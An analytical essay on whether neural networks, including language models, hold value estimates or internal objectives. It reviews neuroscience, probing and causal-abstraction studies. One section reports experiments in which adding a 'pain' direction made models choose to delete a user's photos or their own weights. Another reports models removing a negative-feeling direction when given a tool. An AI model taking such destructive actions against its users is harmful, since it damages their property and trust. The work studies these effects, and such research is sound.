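In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions, and the probability that each brings a reward changes from one block of trials to the next. The researchers assume that the animal keeps an estimate Q for each action and updates it whenever it takes that action:

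new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

If α is 0.1, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a reward of 1. The researchers choose the α that best fits the animal's choices, calculate both estimates for every trial, and test whether a neuron's firing correlates with each. They count the neuron as an action-value neuron if its firing correlates significantly with exactly one of the two estimates. Such studies had reported that 10 to 40% of neurons in the striatum met this criterion.

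Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this analysis to simulated neurons, and to real neurons paired with action-values from unrelated simulated sessions. About 10% of the neurons should have qualified by chance.

| Neurons | Counted as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated neurons that do follow an action-value | 42% |
| Simulated neurons whose firing drifts at random | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey in an unrelated experiment | 36% |
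| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats, paired with unrelated action-values | 43% |

The false positives arise because both quantities change slowly. Suppose a neuron fires less and less during a session because the animal is getting tired, and one action happened to earn more reward early on than later. The neuron's firing will correlate with the value of that action even though the two are unrelated. The significance test treats a session of 174 trials as 174 independent observations, and noise that was independent from trial to trial would rarely correlate strongly with an action-value over that many trials. But if the firing and the action-value each change direction only a few times, the session provides only a handful of independent observations. Running more trials does not help, and for neurons whose firing drifts at random it makes false positives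 more likely, because the correlation needed for significance shrinks as the number of trials grows.

One remedy is to compare each neuron's activity with the action-values from many other sessions. A true action-value neuron should correlate more strongly with the values from its own session than with nearly all the others. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this test to recordings from the basal ganglia (a group of structures that includes the striatum), the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. The test also misses more true cases than the usual analysis does. It detected 29% of simulated action-value neurons, compared with 42% for the usual analysis.

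Besides drift, correlations between choice probability and action-values can cause errors. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also simulated a learner that stores a single number, which determines how likely it is to take one action or the other. Rewards change this number directly, and the learner never estimates the value of either action. When they simulated neurons that follow the probability of the choice, the usual analysis counted 38% of them as action-value neurons. The learner's preference for an action correlates with both fitted action-values, positively with one and negatively with the other. Firing is noisy, so often only one correlation reaches significance, and the analysis wrongly treats the other as absent.

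They propose an experiment that would address both problems. Each trial shows one of four coloured cues, in random order, and the cue determines the probability of reward for each action. After the animal has learned the cues, researchers test each neuron's activity against the actual reward probabilities instead of estimates that change slowly. Because the sequence is random, drifting activity has no systematic relation to it. To count as an action-value neuron, a neuron's activity must also correlate with both the sum of the two probabilities and the difference between them. The activity of a neuron that represents only the animal's preference correlates with the difference but not the sum. In simulations, this method identified 32% of action-value neurons, and wrongly included 5% of the preference neurons and 0.2% of the drifting ones.

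Researchers who had reported action-value neurons responded by reanalysing their own recordings. In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) used several tests that account for drift and still found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in most of the rat brain regions they examined. When they compared each neuron's activity with action-values from other sessions, they found fewer such neurons, but still more than expected by chance in several regions, including the striatum. They argue that this comparison can be too strict. The better side switched about every 40 trials in their experiments, so sessions often had similar action-values, and a true action-value neuron would also correlate with action-values from other sessions.

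They also found that many of these neurons followed the sum of the action-values, the difference between them, or both. Drift therefore probably does not explain all the signals. But this mixture does not show that the brain calculates a value for each action and compares the results, which is what Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein think the claim that neurons represent action-values should mean.

### Value for learning and value for acting

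The learner with a single stored number is a simple example of policy learning, in which rewards adjust the tendency to act. Hayden and Niv describe a case where four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A system that learns a policy may end up always taking the third action, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. These weights don't show that the second action was better than the first, or that the fourth was as good as the third.

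Some human choices look as if they were learned without values. In a 2015 experiment, people learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward, and which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. Later, given a choice between the worse option from the reward pair and the better option from the punishment pair, they tended to pick the one from the punishment pair. This makes sense if they had learned to choose one option and avoid the other within each pair. It also makes sense if they had learned values scaled to each pair, and Hayden and Niv accept that this kind of valuation can explain similar effects of context.

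In 2021, Bennett, Niv and Langdon proposed policy learning as a minimal, "value-free" model of how animals learn from reward. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that it is not value-free, because the system still needs values in order to learn. They point to the formula behind policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO:

change in the policy's parameters ∝ average of Q(s, a) × ∇ ln π(a|s)

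The gradient ∇ ln π(a|s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action more likely. The action-value Q(s, a) determines how far to move the parameters in that direction.

The simplest method of this kind, REINFORCE, estimates the action-value by the return that followed the action. Suppose the lookup network from the corridor starts with random entries and happens to walk from cell 3 to cell 4 and then to cell 5. The return is 0.9 after the first move and 1 after the second, so the update strengthens both. If the update used only the immediate reward, these numbers would be 0 and 1, and the entries for cells 1, 2 and 3 would never change. Many experiments with animals involve single choices that bring an immediate reward, so the reward and the return are the same. Fox and Loewenstein think this has made it easy to overlook the role of value in learning.

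They call the values in REINFORCE "volatile" because the algorithm uses each one for an update and then discards it. The policy never uses them to choose actions.

One could object that a return added up after the event is not a valuation in the economists' sense, because it was not used to make the choice. Some policy-gradient methods do not even add up returns. They keep a fading record of recent actions and adjust how likely those actions are whenever a reward arrives. Fox and Loewenstein acknowledge this in a footnote and reply that one could still calculate the value from such a system by a mathematical transformation. This reply is weak because one can also calculate a reward from the logits of a language model with random weights. But their main point holds for methods that use returns or a critic, and it is compatible with much of what Hayden and Niv say, since an animal could need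 values to learn and still choose without using them.

The distinction matters more for an artificial network than for an animal. An animal's brain both learns and acts, so if its learning requires values, they must be somewhere in the brain. Fox and Loewenstein insist that the agent in their models is the whole algorithm, including the part that updates the policy. A network deployed with frozen weights lacks that part. The values used in training help explain why the network acts as it does, just as the number 0.9 helps explain the lookup network's entry for cell 3, but the network need not contain them.

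A frozen network may still contain value estimates, and researchers have looked for them in language models. Some networks can also learn from rewards in their input, even though their weights no longer change. This learning has to happen in the network's activations, so Fox and Loewenstein's argument would apply again, and we would have more reason to expect something like a value estimate inside the network.

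## Value signals found inside trained networks

Claims to have found a value estimate inside a trained network vary in strength. Researchers may show that they can decode the estimate from the network's activations, that later computation uses it, or that it is sometimes wrong and its errors cause the network to make mistakes. They may also show that the network uses the estimate to rank outcomes and choose among them, as an internal objective requires.

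All four hold for the planning network in the corridor. In cell 4, its activations include the values 1 and 0.81 for its two moves, and its choice depends on them. If its map lacks the new door from cell 1 to cell 5, it calculates a value of 0.729 for cell 1 instead of 1 and takes the longer route. It also chooses by comparing where its moves lead. Most studies of language models have shown only that researchers can decode some quantity, but a few have shown more.

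### When activations represent something

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

A state must do more than carry information to count as a representation, because almost everything carries some information. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state can only carry information that is true, so a representation that is sometimes false must do more than carry information in his sense.

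*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's criterion about misrepresentation. Harding includes it because correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure, but the paper argues that neither explains anything alone. This seems right, since a network could have the correct values and still fail because it compares them badly. Errors are still useful evidence, even if they are not part of the definition. If a network's value for one cell is too low, and its moves go wrong in just the way a low value would cause, the network probably relies on that value and not on something that usually accompanies it.

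Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A network can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The conditions carry over fairly easily to value estimates. An accurate estimate predicts the reward the system goes on to get. A coherent estimate fits the other estimates, so that in the corridor the value of cell 3 is 0.9 times that of cell 4. A uniform estimate works the same way across domains, such as mathematics and computer code. An estimate meets the use condition if the network uses it to produce its output.

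Herrmann and Levinstein also answer the objection that a language model cannot have beliefs because it only predicts text. They reply that training selects for predicting text, and a network might track the truth to predict text better. By the same reasoning, a language model might estimate its chances of success even though nobody trained it to. But none of their conditions for belief involves wanting anything, since a person's belief that a train will be late can meet them all.

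### What a probe shows

A probe can decode values from a network that has none. Suppose the lookup network has four activations, one for each cell in which it must choose, and sets the one for its current cell to 1 and the others to 0. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It gives the correct value in every cell if its weights are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, but weights of 3, 1, 4 and 1 would make it give the first four digits of pi just as reliably. The activations record only which cell the network is in, and the values come from the probe's weights.

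In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. Researchers train a second probe on the same activations but with random labels, for instance by assigning each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary category. If the second probe is as accurate as the first, researchers can learn little about the network from the first probe's success. In the lookup network, probes predict both the real and the random labels perfectly.

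A probe that passes this test may still be picking up something simple in the input. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tests for this by replacing the network's activations with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers calculated from the words that tend to occur near it. To represent a name or a sentence, Barenholtz averaged the lists for its words, so no network processed the text. Probes on these averages still accounted for 50 to 59% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world. Probes on language models did considerably better, so the models add something, but a claim about what a model has computed should rest on that improvement over word associations.

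Neither control can show that the network uses what the probe finds. A network may carry information forward simply because nothing has removed it.

### Value estimates in Pong agents

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues made an early attempt to find values in game-playing networks. They used PPO to train agents to play the video game Pong against each other, with separate networks for the policy and the critic. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, a position worth f to one player should be worth −f to the other. They trained a probe to find a quantity with this property, without telling it the value of any position. Its loss was

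(f + f′)² + α[(1 − |f|)² + (1 − |f′|)²]

where f and f′ are the probe's outputs for the same moment seen from the two sides. The second part stops the probe from giving 0 for everything.

The probe worked in the later layers of the critic. In the policy network, it instead found which side the ball was on or approaching. The reason is the form of the loss. Suppose the probe gives +1 if the ball is on the opponent's side and −1 if it is on the player's own side. The outputs for the two players always cancel and both have size 1, so the loss is 0. True value estimates of 0.3 for one player and −0.3 for the other would also cancel, but their size is below 1, so the loss would be 0.98α. The loss is therefore lower for the ball's position than for any moderate estimate of value.

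When Dumas and colleagues instead trained probes to predict the critic's output, they found values in the policy network too. This is weak evidence that the policy evaluates positions, because the value in Pong depends mostly on where the ball and paddles are, and a probe that can read their locations might compute the value itself. They also did not measure the accuracy of any of their probes, and their critic rated most positions as even until the ball had passed a player.

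### A "reward subsystem" in language models

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for value signals in language models that solve problems. They rewarded only correct final answers, so the value of a half-written answer is its chance of ending up correct, as it was for the critic trained on mathematics problems.

A neuron here is one of the several hundred to several thousand numbers that make up a model's hidden state at a given layer. The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the value from the hidden state. They trained it so that its prediction after each token would match its prediction after the next one, and its last prediction would match the reward. They then added up the sizes of the weights connecting each neuron to the probe and kept the neurons with the largest totals. Less than 1% of the neurons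 in a layer predicted success about as well as the whole layer did, and the researchers called these value neurons. They found value neurons in models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, on tests of mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. A few neurons are therefore enough to make the prediction, though the other neurons may contain the same information.

The value neurons' predictions are only modestly accurate before the model starts to write. Across four models and two sets of problems, they scored a problem the model would solve above one it would fail 67% of the time on average. Question length alone ranked the pair correctly 62% of the time, and was more accurate than the value neurons in two of the eight combinations of model and problem set. Question length could therefore produce false positives, much as slow drift did in brain recordings. Once the answer was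 complete, the value neurons' accuracy was mostly above 80%.

In animals, dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. To look for similar neurons in a language model, Xu and colleagues split each solution into paragraphs and had the model finish it several times from each break. If two of ten attempts succeed before a paragraph and eight of ten succeed after it, the paragraph raises the value by 0.6. They trained another probe to predict these changes and called the neurons it relied on most "dopamine neurons". The activity of one such neuron peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when the model made a mistake. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes averaged 0.28 across layers, counting only paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3.

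The second probe helped choose between drafts. At each break, the model wrote four candidate paragraphs, and a program kept the one the probe scored highest. Three models solved 72.3% of competition problems from MATH500 this way, compared with 66.1% when the program picked a paragraph at random. But the researchers' program ranked the paragraphs, so the result does not show that the model ever ranks them itself.

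### What happens without the value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model depends on its value neurons by setting the top 1% of them to zero, one layer at a time, in four early layers. They compared the effect with zeroing the same number of other neurons.

| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
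| Neurons from a probe trained to predict the next token | 76.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Neurons that a standard pruning method ranks as important | 65.8% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |

Zeroing value neurons in one layer reduced accuracy to 1.2%. Doing so in another layer lowered accuracy by 40 points on school mathematics and 16 points on science questions, but barely affected two tests of factual recall. The researchers suggest that the neurons may be specific to reward.

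The large drop in accuracy shows that the model depends on these neurons, but not that it uses them to estimate value. A single neuron usually contributes to many things, and a model that had lost only this estimate should still be able to do arithmetic. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They point out that the value neurons overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations, and that they might have found different neurons with a different sample of answers.

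Another possible and simpler explanation for the contrast with factual recall is that solutions to mathematics problems are much longer. If the damage caused a mistake that ruined the answer once every 500 tokens on average, a 10-token answer would avoid such a mistake 98% of the time, but a 500-token solution would avoid one only 37% of the time. Testing recall in long answers, or reasoning in very short ones, could check this explanation.

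The neurons seem to be a stable feature of the models. The researchers compared Qwen-2.5-7B with two models that other developers had trained from it with reinforcement learning. In each comparison, about 44% of the top 1% of value neurons were the same, compared with 1% expected by chance. The probe for predicting the next token picked almost entirely different neurons, so the value neurons are not simply the ones any probe would pick. A value probe trained on MATH500 also worked on school mathematics, where it ranked solvable problems above unsolvable ones 69% of the time.

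The overlap with the original model helps show where the signal comes from. That model had learned by predicting text and had not yet gone through the reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, so its value neurons cannot be traces of a critic or of that training reward. They are "reward-related" because Xu and colleagues chose to reward correct answers.

### Predicting success and wanting it

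With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and almost no discounting, the expected reward, the probability of being correct and a well-calibrated level of confidence are all the same number, so no analysis of these experiments could distinguish them. They would differ if problems were worth different amounts. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of solving a problem worth 10 points and a 90% chance of solving one worth 1 point. The first problem has a value of 3 and the second has a value of 0.9, so an estimate of value should be higher for the first, while an estimate of confidence should be higher for the second.

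A network could predict reward without pursuing it, though the name "reward subsystem" also suggests that the model is in some sense after the reward. Suppose a spectator is forecasting a football match. She gives the home team a 50% chance of winning, raises it to 75% when they score, and lowers it to 55% when one of their defenders is sent off. If we could decode these forecasts from her brain, we would find something like value neurons tracking the probability and something like dopamine neurons tracking its changes. But we could not tell which team she supports, if any, because a fan of either team or a neutral journalist could make the same forecasts.

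She may also act on the forecast, for example by leaving early to catch her train when it reaches 95%. If the forecast was wrong, she misses an equaliser. The forecast carries information, she uses it, and it can mislead her, so it meets all of Harding's criteria even though she may not care who wins.

A language model's estimate of success may not be part of an internal objective, even though the model is arguably like a player, since it writes the answer whose success it is predicting. A player who has taken a bribe can use the same forecast as an honest player, but to choose the pass that makes winning less likely. A language model might use its estimate to decide how much working to show, or when to say that it is unsure. For the estimate to be part of an internal objective, the model would have to compare possible continuations by their chances of success and favour the better ones.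 Xu and colleagues do not test whether models do this.

### The pain axis

Pain is an interesting test case because, unlike a forecast, it seems to involve motivation. A signal that worked like pain inside a network would count against the outcomes that cause it, as a negative reward would. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for such a signal in 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families.

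They wrote 200 short sentences, each followed by "I feel:". Half described physical pain, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, or repeated failure. The other half, the controls, described fear, anger and disgust, bad events, harmless bodily sensations, or nothing in particular. They averaged a model's activations over each half and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. They then removed the part of this direction that lay along the main ways the control sentences differed from one another. Lake (2026), in *Researchers found a ‘pain’ signal inside AI models*, quotes Berg comparing this to seeing which areas light up when a person lies in a brain scanner.

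On held-out sentences, a painful sentence scored higher on the pain axis than a control 91 to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Barenholtz reached 85 to 88% with static word embeddings, which means that the words alone are enough to produce much of this separation. Tagliabue and colleagues reply that embeddings do not reproduce another of their findings. The average score on the pain axis was 0.43 standard deviations above the mean in conversations where a user insulted, rejected or manipulated the model, and 0.60 below it when the user described their own suffering. With embeddings, this gap was much smaller or reversed. The score also fell when the researchers rewrote some of the insults so that users aimed them at themselves, although the words were nearly the same, so the axis seems to track who the target is. But they took these measurements just as the model was about to reply,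 so the axis might represent the pain of whoever speaks next, which could include a character the model is writing.

They tested the direction's effect by adding it to each model's activations while the model completed neutral sentences, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. As they increased the strength, the completions went from vague discomfort to statements about being worthless, unloved or a failure, and then to repetition or nonsense. Hardly any of the completions described bodily pain.

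They also gave three Qwen 2.5 models a choice between two buttons. They had first fine-tuned the models not to deny having feelings, so the results may not hold for the released versions. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model chose the first option with no change, with a random direction of the same size, and with directions for three emotional states.

| Options | No change | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
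|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Send a false answer, or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The pain direction affects the model's choices, and the effect is more than general confusion, because the model answered factual questions as well as before. In a test of 100 random directions on four similar choices, at most five matched the pain direction's effect on any one choice.

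These choices do not look like attempts to escape pain, although McRae (2026), in *Some AI models will hurt you to make their pain go away*, described an early version of the research in those terms. The model chose to delete the photos 75% of the time when the button promised no relief, but only 55% of the time when it did. When relief had no downside, the model chose it 56% of the time, compared with 86% without the pain direction.

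The choices do not seem to reflect a ranking of outcomes either. The researchers asked the model which of two buttons would be better to press and, separately, which would be worse. Without the pain direction, it always gave opposite answers. With it, the model picked the harmful button for both questions on 52% of prompts, and it never picked the harmful button as better and the harmless one as worse. The pain direction seems to bias the model toward picking the harmful button whichever question it is asked.

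The effect also depends on an artificial intervention of a particular strength. At half that strength, most choices hardly changed, and at one and a half times that strength, they depended on which button came first. Ordinary insults and manipulation from users also raise the model's score on the pain axis, but they never led it to press the harmful button in 560 choices.

Tagliabue and colleagues define pain as an internal state that is typically aversive and linked to attempts to avoid or end it. They report the lack of relief-seeking as an important difference from pain, but suggest that the direction might correspond to passive coping, as when animals that have received inescapable shocks stop trying to get away. This is possible, but if both seeking relief and not seeking it count as signs of pain, neither result supports calling the direction pain. The experiments support the plainer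 description that the direction distinguishes sentences about pain from other sentences and, at a certain strength, makes some models choose destructive options.

They cite another experiment, by Berg and Kaiser, that found something closer to aversion. It used a direction for negative feeling in general. Models removed this direction when they had a tool to do so, and they avoided options that came with the direction. We would expect models to avoid options that lead to a state if that state counts against those options.

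### Matching a whole algorithm to a network

Changing one quantity and observing an effect leaves many explanations open. A stricter method, based on causal abstraction, is to write down the algorithm a network supposedly follows and check that each of the algorithm's variables has the right effects inside the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares neural networks to the weather or an economy, where many small variables interact and explanations have to refer to larger patterns.

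Researchers can test whether a network follows the algorithm "calculate the value of going right and the value of going left, then make the move with the higher value" by swapping activations between inputs. In cell 1, going right has a value of 0.729 and going left 0.656. In cell 4, the values are 1 and 0.81. We run the network in cell 1 and record the activations that may hold the value of going right. We then run it in cell 4 and replace the same activations with the recorded ones. The algorithm would now compare 0.729 with 0.81 and go left. If the network also goes left, which it never normally does, the algorithm has passed a demanding test. Researchers repeat such swaps for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

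A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually look for it with an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates, convert the result back into activations, and let the network continue. They train the map so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's after each swap. Most studies allow only linear maps, which in effect rotate the axes.

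Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, this test is almost empty. Any algorithm then matches any network, under five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output;
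- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network and the algorithm give the same outputs.

This is because the map itself can carry out the algorithm. The activations in each layer identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's variables from them. After a swap, it can compute the algorithm's new output and convert the coordinates back into activations that lead to that output.

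Suppose a version of the lookup network meets these conditions. Its activations encode only which cell it is in. A map can still label the activations for cell 4 with the values 1 and 0.81. When we swap in the 0.729 from cell 1, the map returns activations that make the network go left. The lookup network then passes the test for an algorithm that compares values, even though the values are only in the map.

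Writing the algorithm into the map guarantees a fit, just as writing a system's behaviour into a reward guarantees that the reward fits its policy. We therefore learn nothing from the fit in either case. The theorem does require that the network and the algorithm give the same outputs, which may or may not be true. But we can check this by watching the network's behaviour, so we learn nothing more from the unrestricted test.

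Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task. One task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to". The algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person named and outputs the other name. With a non-linear map, language models with random weights matched this algorithm perfectly after swaps. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer map, it matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training.

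### Which maps to allow

Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial result. In the model with 410 million parameters, the linear map's success rose roughly with the model's ability, as we would expect if the map detects something the model has learned. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they do not always do this, so a linear map could miss a value that a network uses. A linear map can also contribute something the model has not learned, since the linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the answer right.

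Another option is to allow more complicated maps but penalize their complexity. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much, and they note that researchers had the same unresolved argument about probes. Comparing results with those from untrained networks, which serves the same purpose as a control task for probes, seems more useful than a fixed limit. The linear map worked well only after training, which is some evidence that the model had learned the algorithm. The eight-layer map also worked before training, so its success afterward is no evidence of this.

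A third requirement is that the map should work in new cases. This is the most promising restriction, because the predictive reading requires the same of a reward description. We should be able to use a map fitted in one set of mazes to predict what a swap will do in mazes with different walls. The new cases have to be different enough, however. Sutter and colleagues found that maps trained on sentences with one set of names generalised to new sentences with the same names, even in random networks, but usually failed to match the algorithm on sentences with other names.

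A map that meets all these requirements supports only the algorithm that researchers tested. Suppose such a map showed that a language model estimates its chance of success and writes out more steps when the estimate is low. A wrong estimate would then lead the model to write too little or too much. But the model would use the estimate to decide how much to write, as the spectator uses her forecast to decide when to leave, and not to rank outcomes.

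## Experiments that can tell an internal objective from a redescription

A revaluation test changes what one outcome is worth to the network and checks whether its choices change to match. If the network has an internal objective, this change should redirect many of its actions at once, including actions that nobody retrained, while its beliefs and skills stay the same. A reward description only summarises the network's past behaviour and does not predict these shifts, so we would have to observe the network again after the change and fit a new description.

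### Outcome devaluation in rats

In an experiment published in 1981, the psychologists Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. The researchers then made the rats ill after they ate the pellets, so the rats came to dislike the pellets. When the rats could press the lever again, they pressed it less.

The lever delivered no pellets during this final test, so the rats could not learn from the test itself that pressing led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are bad.

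An action is goal-directed if an animal does it less once its outcome loses value, and habitual if the animal keeps doing it. According to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), lever pressing tends to be goal-directed after moderate training but habitual after extensive training or disruption of the prefrontal cortex. The pressing may look the same in both cases until the experimenter devalues the food pellets it earns.

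Habits are harder to produce in people. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe five failed attempts to create them in healthy volunteers through extra training. In another experiment they describe, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for worthless outcomes more often than healthy people did. The patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome, so their persistence may not have been habit. Someone who doesn't know what an action leads to has no reason to stop when the outcome loses its value. A failed revaluation test is therefore informative only if we check separately whether the subject knows which action leads to which outcome.

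### Moving the worth in the corridor

Suppose we move the worth of 1 that the planning network stores for cell 5 to cell 1, where episodes now end, without changing the network's map or its method of calculation. Going left is now worth 1 from cell 2, 0.9 from cell 3 and 0.81 from cell 4, and it is the better move in each, so this one edit makes the network go left from all three cells. The lookup network stores no worth for any cell, so to make it go left we would have to rewrite its entries for cells 2, 3 and 4 one at a time.

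A single edit also makes the direction network turn around, so we still need to move the worth to cell 3 to rule that network out.

Another design passes some of these tests without planning. A successor representation stores, for each state, how often the agent can expect to visit every other state, with later visits counting for less. *Reward Bases* gives the formula for the values:

V(x) = Σ M(x, y) r(y), summed over all states y

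M stores the forecasts and r stores the worth of each state. If r changes, the new values follow immediately. A system can learn the forecasts from experience without planning, using the same kind of trial-and-error updates it could use to learn values (*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*).

Suppose a successor network learned its forecasts while always walking right. If we move the worth to cell 3, it heads there from both sides, just as the planning network does. If we move the worth to cell 1, it turns left in cell 2, which is one step away, but has no preference in cell 3. The network learned to forecast walking right after the first step, so from cell 3 it doesn't predict reaching cell 1 whichever way it moves first.

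This network has an internal objective, because it stores what each cell is worth and uses those numbers to choose. It fails in cells 3 and 4 because its forecasts are out of date. A network can therefore fail a revaluation test and still have an objective.

Psychologists can distinguish the two abilities by changing either the rewards or the routes. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment in which people first learned two sequences of three images, each followed by a different reward. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the final images swapped, and chose between the two opening images. Someone who relied on stored forecasts could adjust to swapped rewards, but could adjust to swapped images only after relearning what follows each opening image. Swapping the images changes the route, as the new door in the corridor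 does.

| Network | Worth moved to cell 1 | Worth moved to cell 3 | New door from cell 1 to cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Goes left everywhere | Heads for cell 3 from both sides | Turns back in cell 2 once the door is on its map |
| Lookup | No change | No change | No change |
| Direction | Goes left everywhere if someone reverses its number | No setting works | No setting works |
| Successor | Goes left only in cell 2 | Heads for cell 3 from both sides | No change until it relearns its forecasts |

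### A table for every reward

A larger table can pass both of the tests that move the worth. Suppose it takes the reward's location as an input and has a separate set of entries for each location. With five possible locations and four other cells to start from, it needs only 20 entries. When we change the location, the table switches to another set of entries and all the moves change at once, so its behavior looks exactly like the planning network's.

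One way to tell them apart is to test a situation that the table doesn't cover, such as one where cell 1 is worth 1 and cell 5 is worth 0.9. From cell 3, going left is worth 0.9 and going right 0.81. From cell 4, going left is worth 0.81 and going right 0.9. The planning network therefore goes left from cells 2 and 3 and right from cell 4, but the table has no entries for two rewards. A still larger table could include them, as Block's imaginary machine would, but with ten possible reward levels for each cell, it would need entries for 100,000 combinations.

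We can also change the network's internals and see which choices fail. If we delete the move from cell 3 to cell 4 from the planning network's map, the network can no longer find a route to cell 5 from cells 1, 2 or 3. The deletion spoils all three choices because the network calculates each cell's value from its neighbours' values, whereas damaging one entry in the table spoils only one choice. We can look for the same dependence in a trained network by swapping activations between inputs, the method used in causal abstraction.

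It is debatable whether the larger table has an internal objective. Its input marks one cell as the best, which is a kind of ranking, but it cannot represent one reward as slightly better than another. This borderline case matters because the best-known experiment on a network's goals may have found something similar.

### Editing where the cheese seems to be

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. Turner, who had argued that reward is not the optimization target, was a coauthor. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Using three measures of distance, the researchers could predict which it would do in 82.4% of mazes. Always guessing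 the cheese would have been right in 71.4%. The network therefore seems to have two tendencies, with the layout of the maze affecting which one it follows.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or channels, whose cells correspond to positions in the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes and checked the network's most likely move at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. That move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

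They could also redirect the network by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value. The network then often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

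This comes close to Hacking's standard, but the researchers changed the cheese's apparent location, not its worth. The larger corridor table would also respond to such an edit, since its input is a location. To change the cheese's worth, we would have to make the network indifferent or averse to cheese wherever the cheese was, without changing its apparent location.

A maze with only one kind of object is poorly suited to testing whether an agent ranks objects. Brown and Young's agents, which chose between objects of different colours and shapes, would be better subjects. If an agent stores how much it values crosses, editing that quantity should shift every choice that involves a cross, including choices between objects it never saw in training. After the edit, the agent should still be able to navigate to every object.

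### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error. Unlike MuZero, the network had no built-in model of the game or search procedure.

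They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the board itself. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes improved, as we would expect if the network was still computing its plan.

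To test whether the plan affects behaviour, they built levels with a short route and a long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the right move to the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they edited, compared with 28 to 34% when they used random probes. When the routes were ones along which the agent had to push a box, the edits succeeded in 56 to 81% of levels with the trained probe and 4 to 32% with random probes.

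If the activations only recorded moves that the network had chosen by other means, editing them would not have changed the route. The researchers marked only the first step of the long route, so even if the edits just triggered the next move, that would not explain the rest. The random probes are still a reason for caution, because even a meaningless disturbance can sometimes divert the agent.

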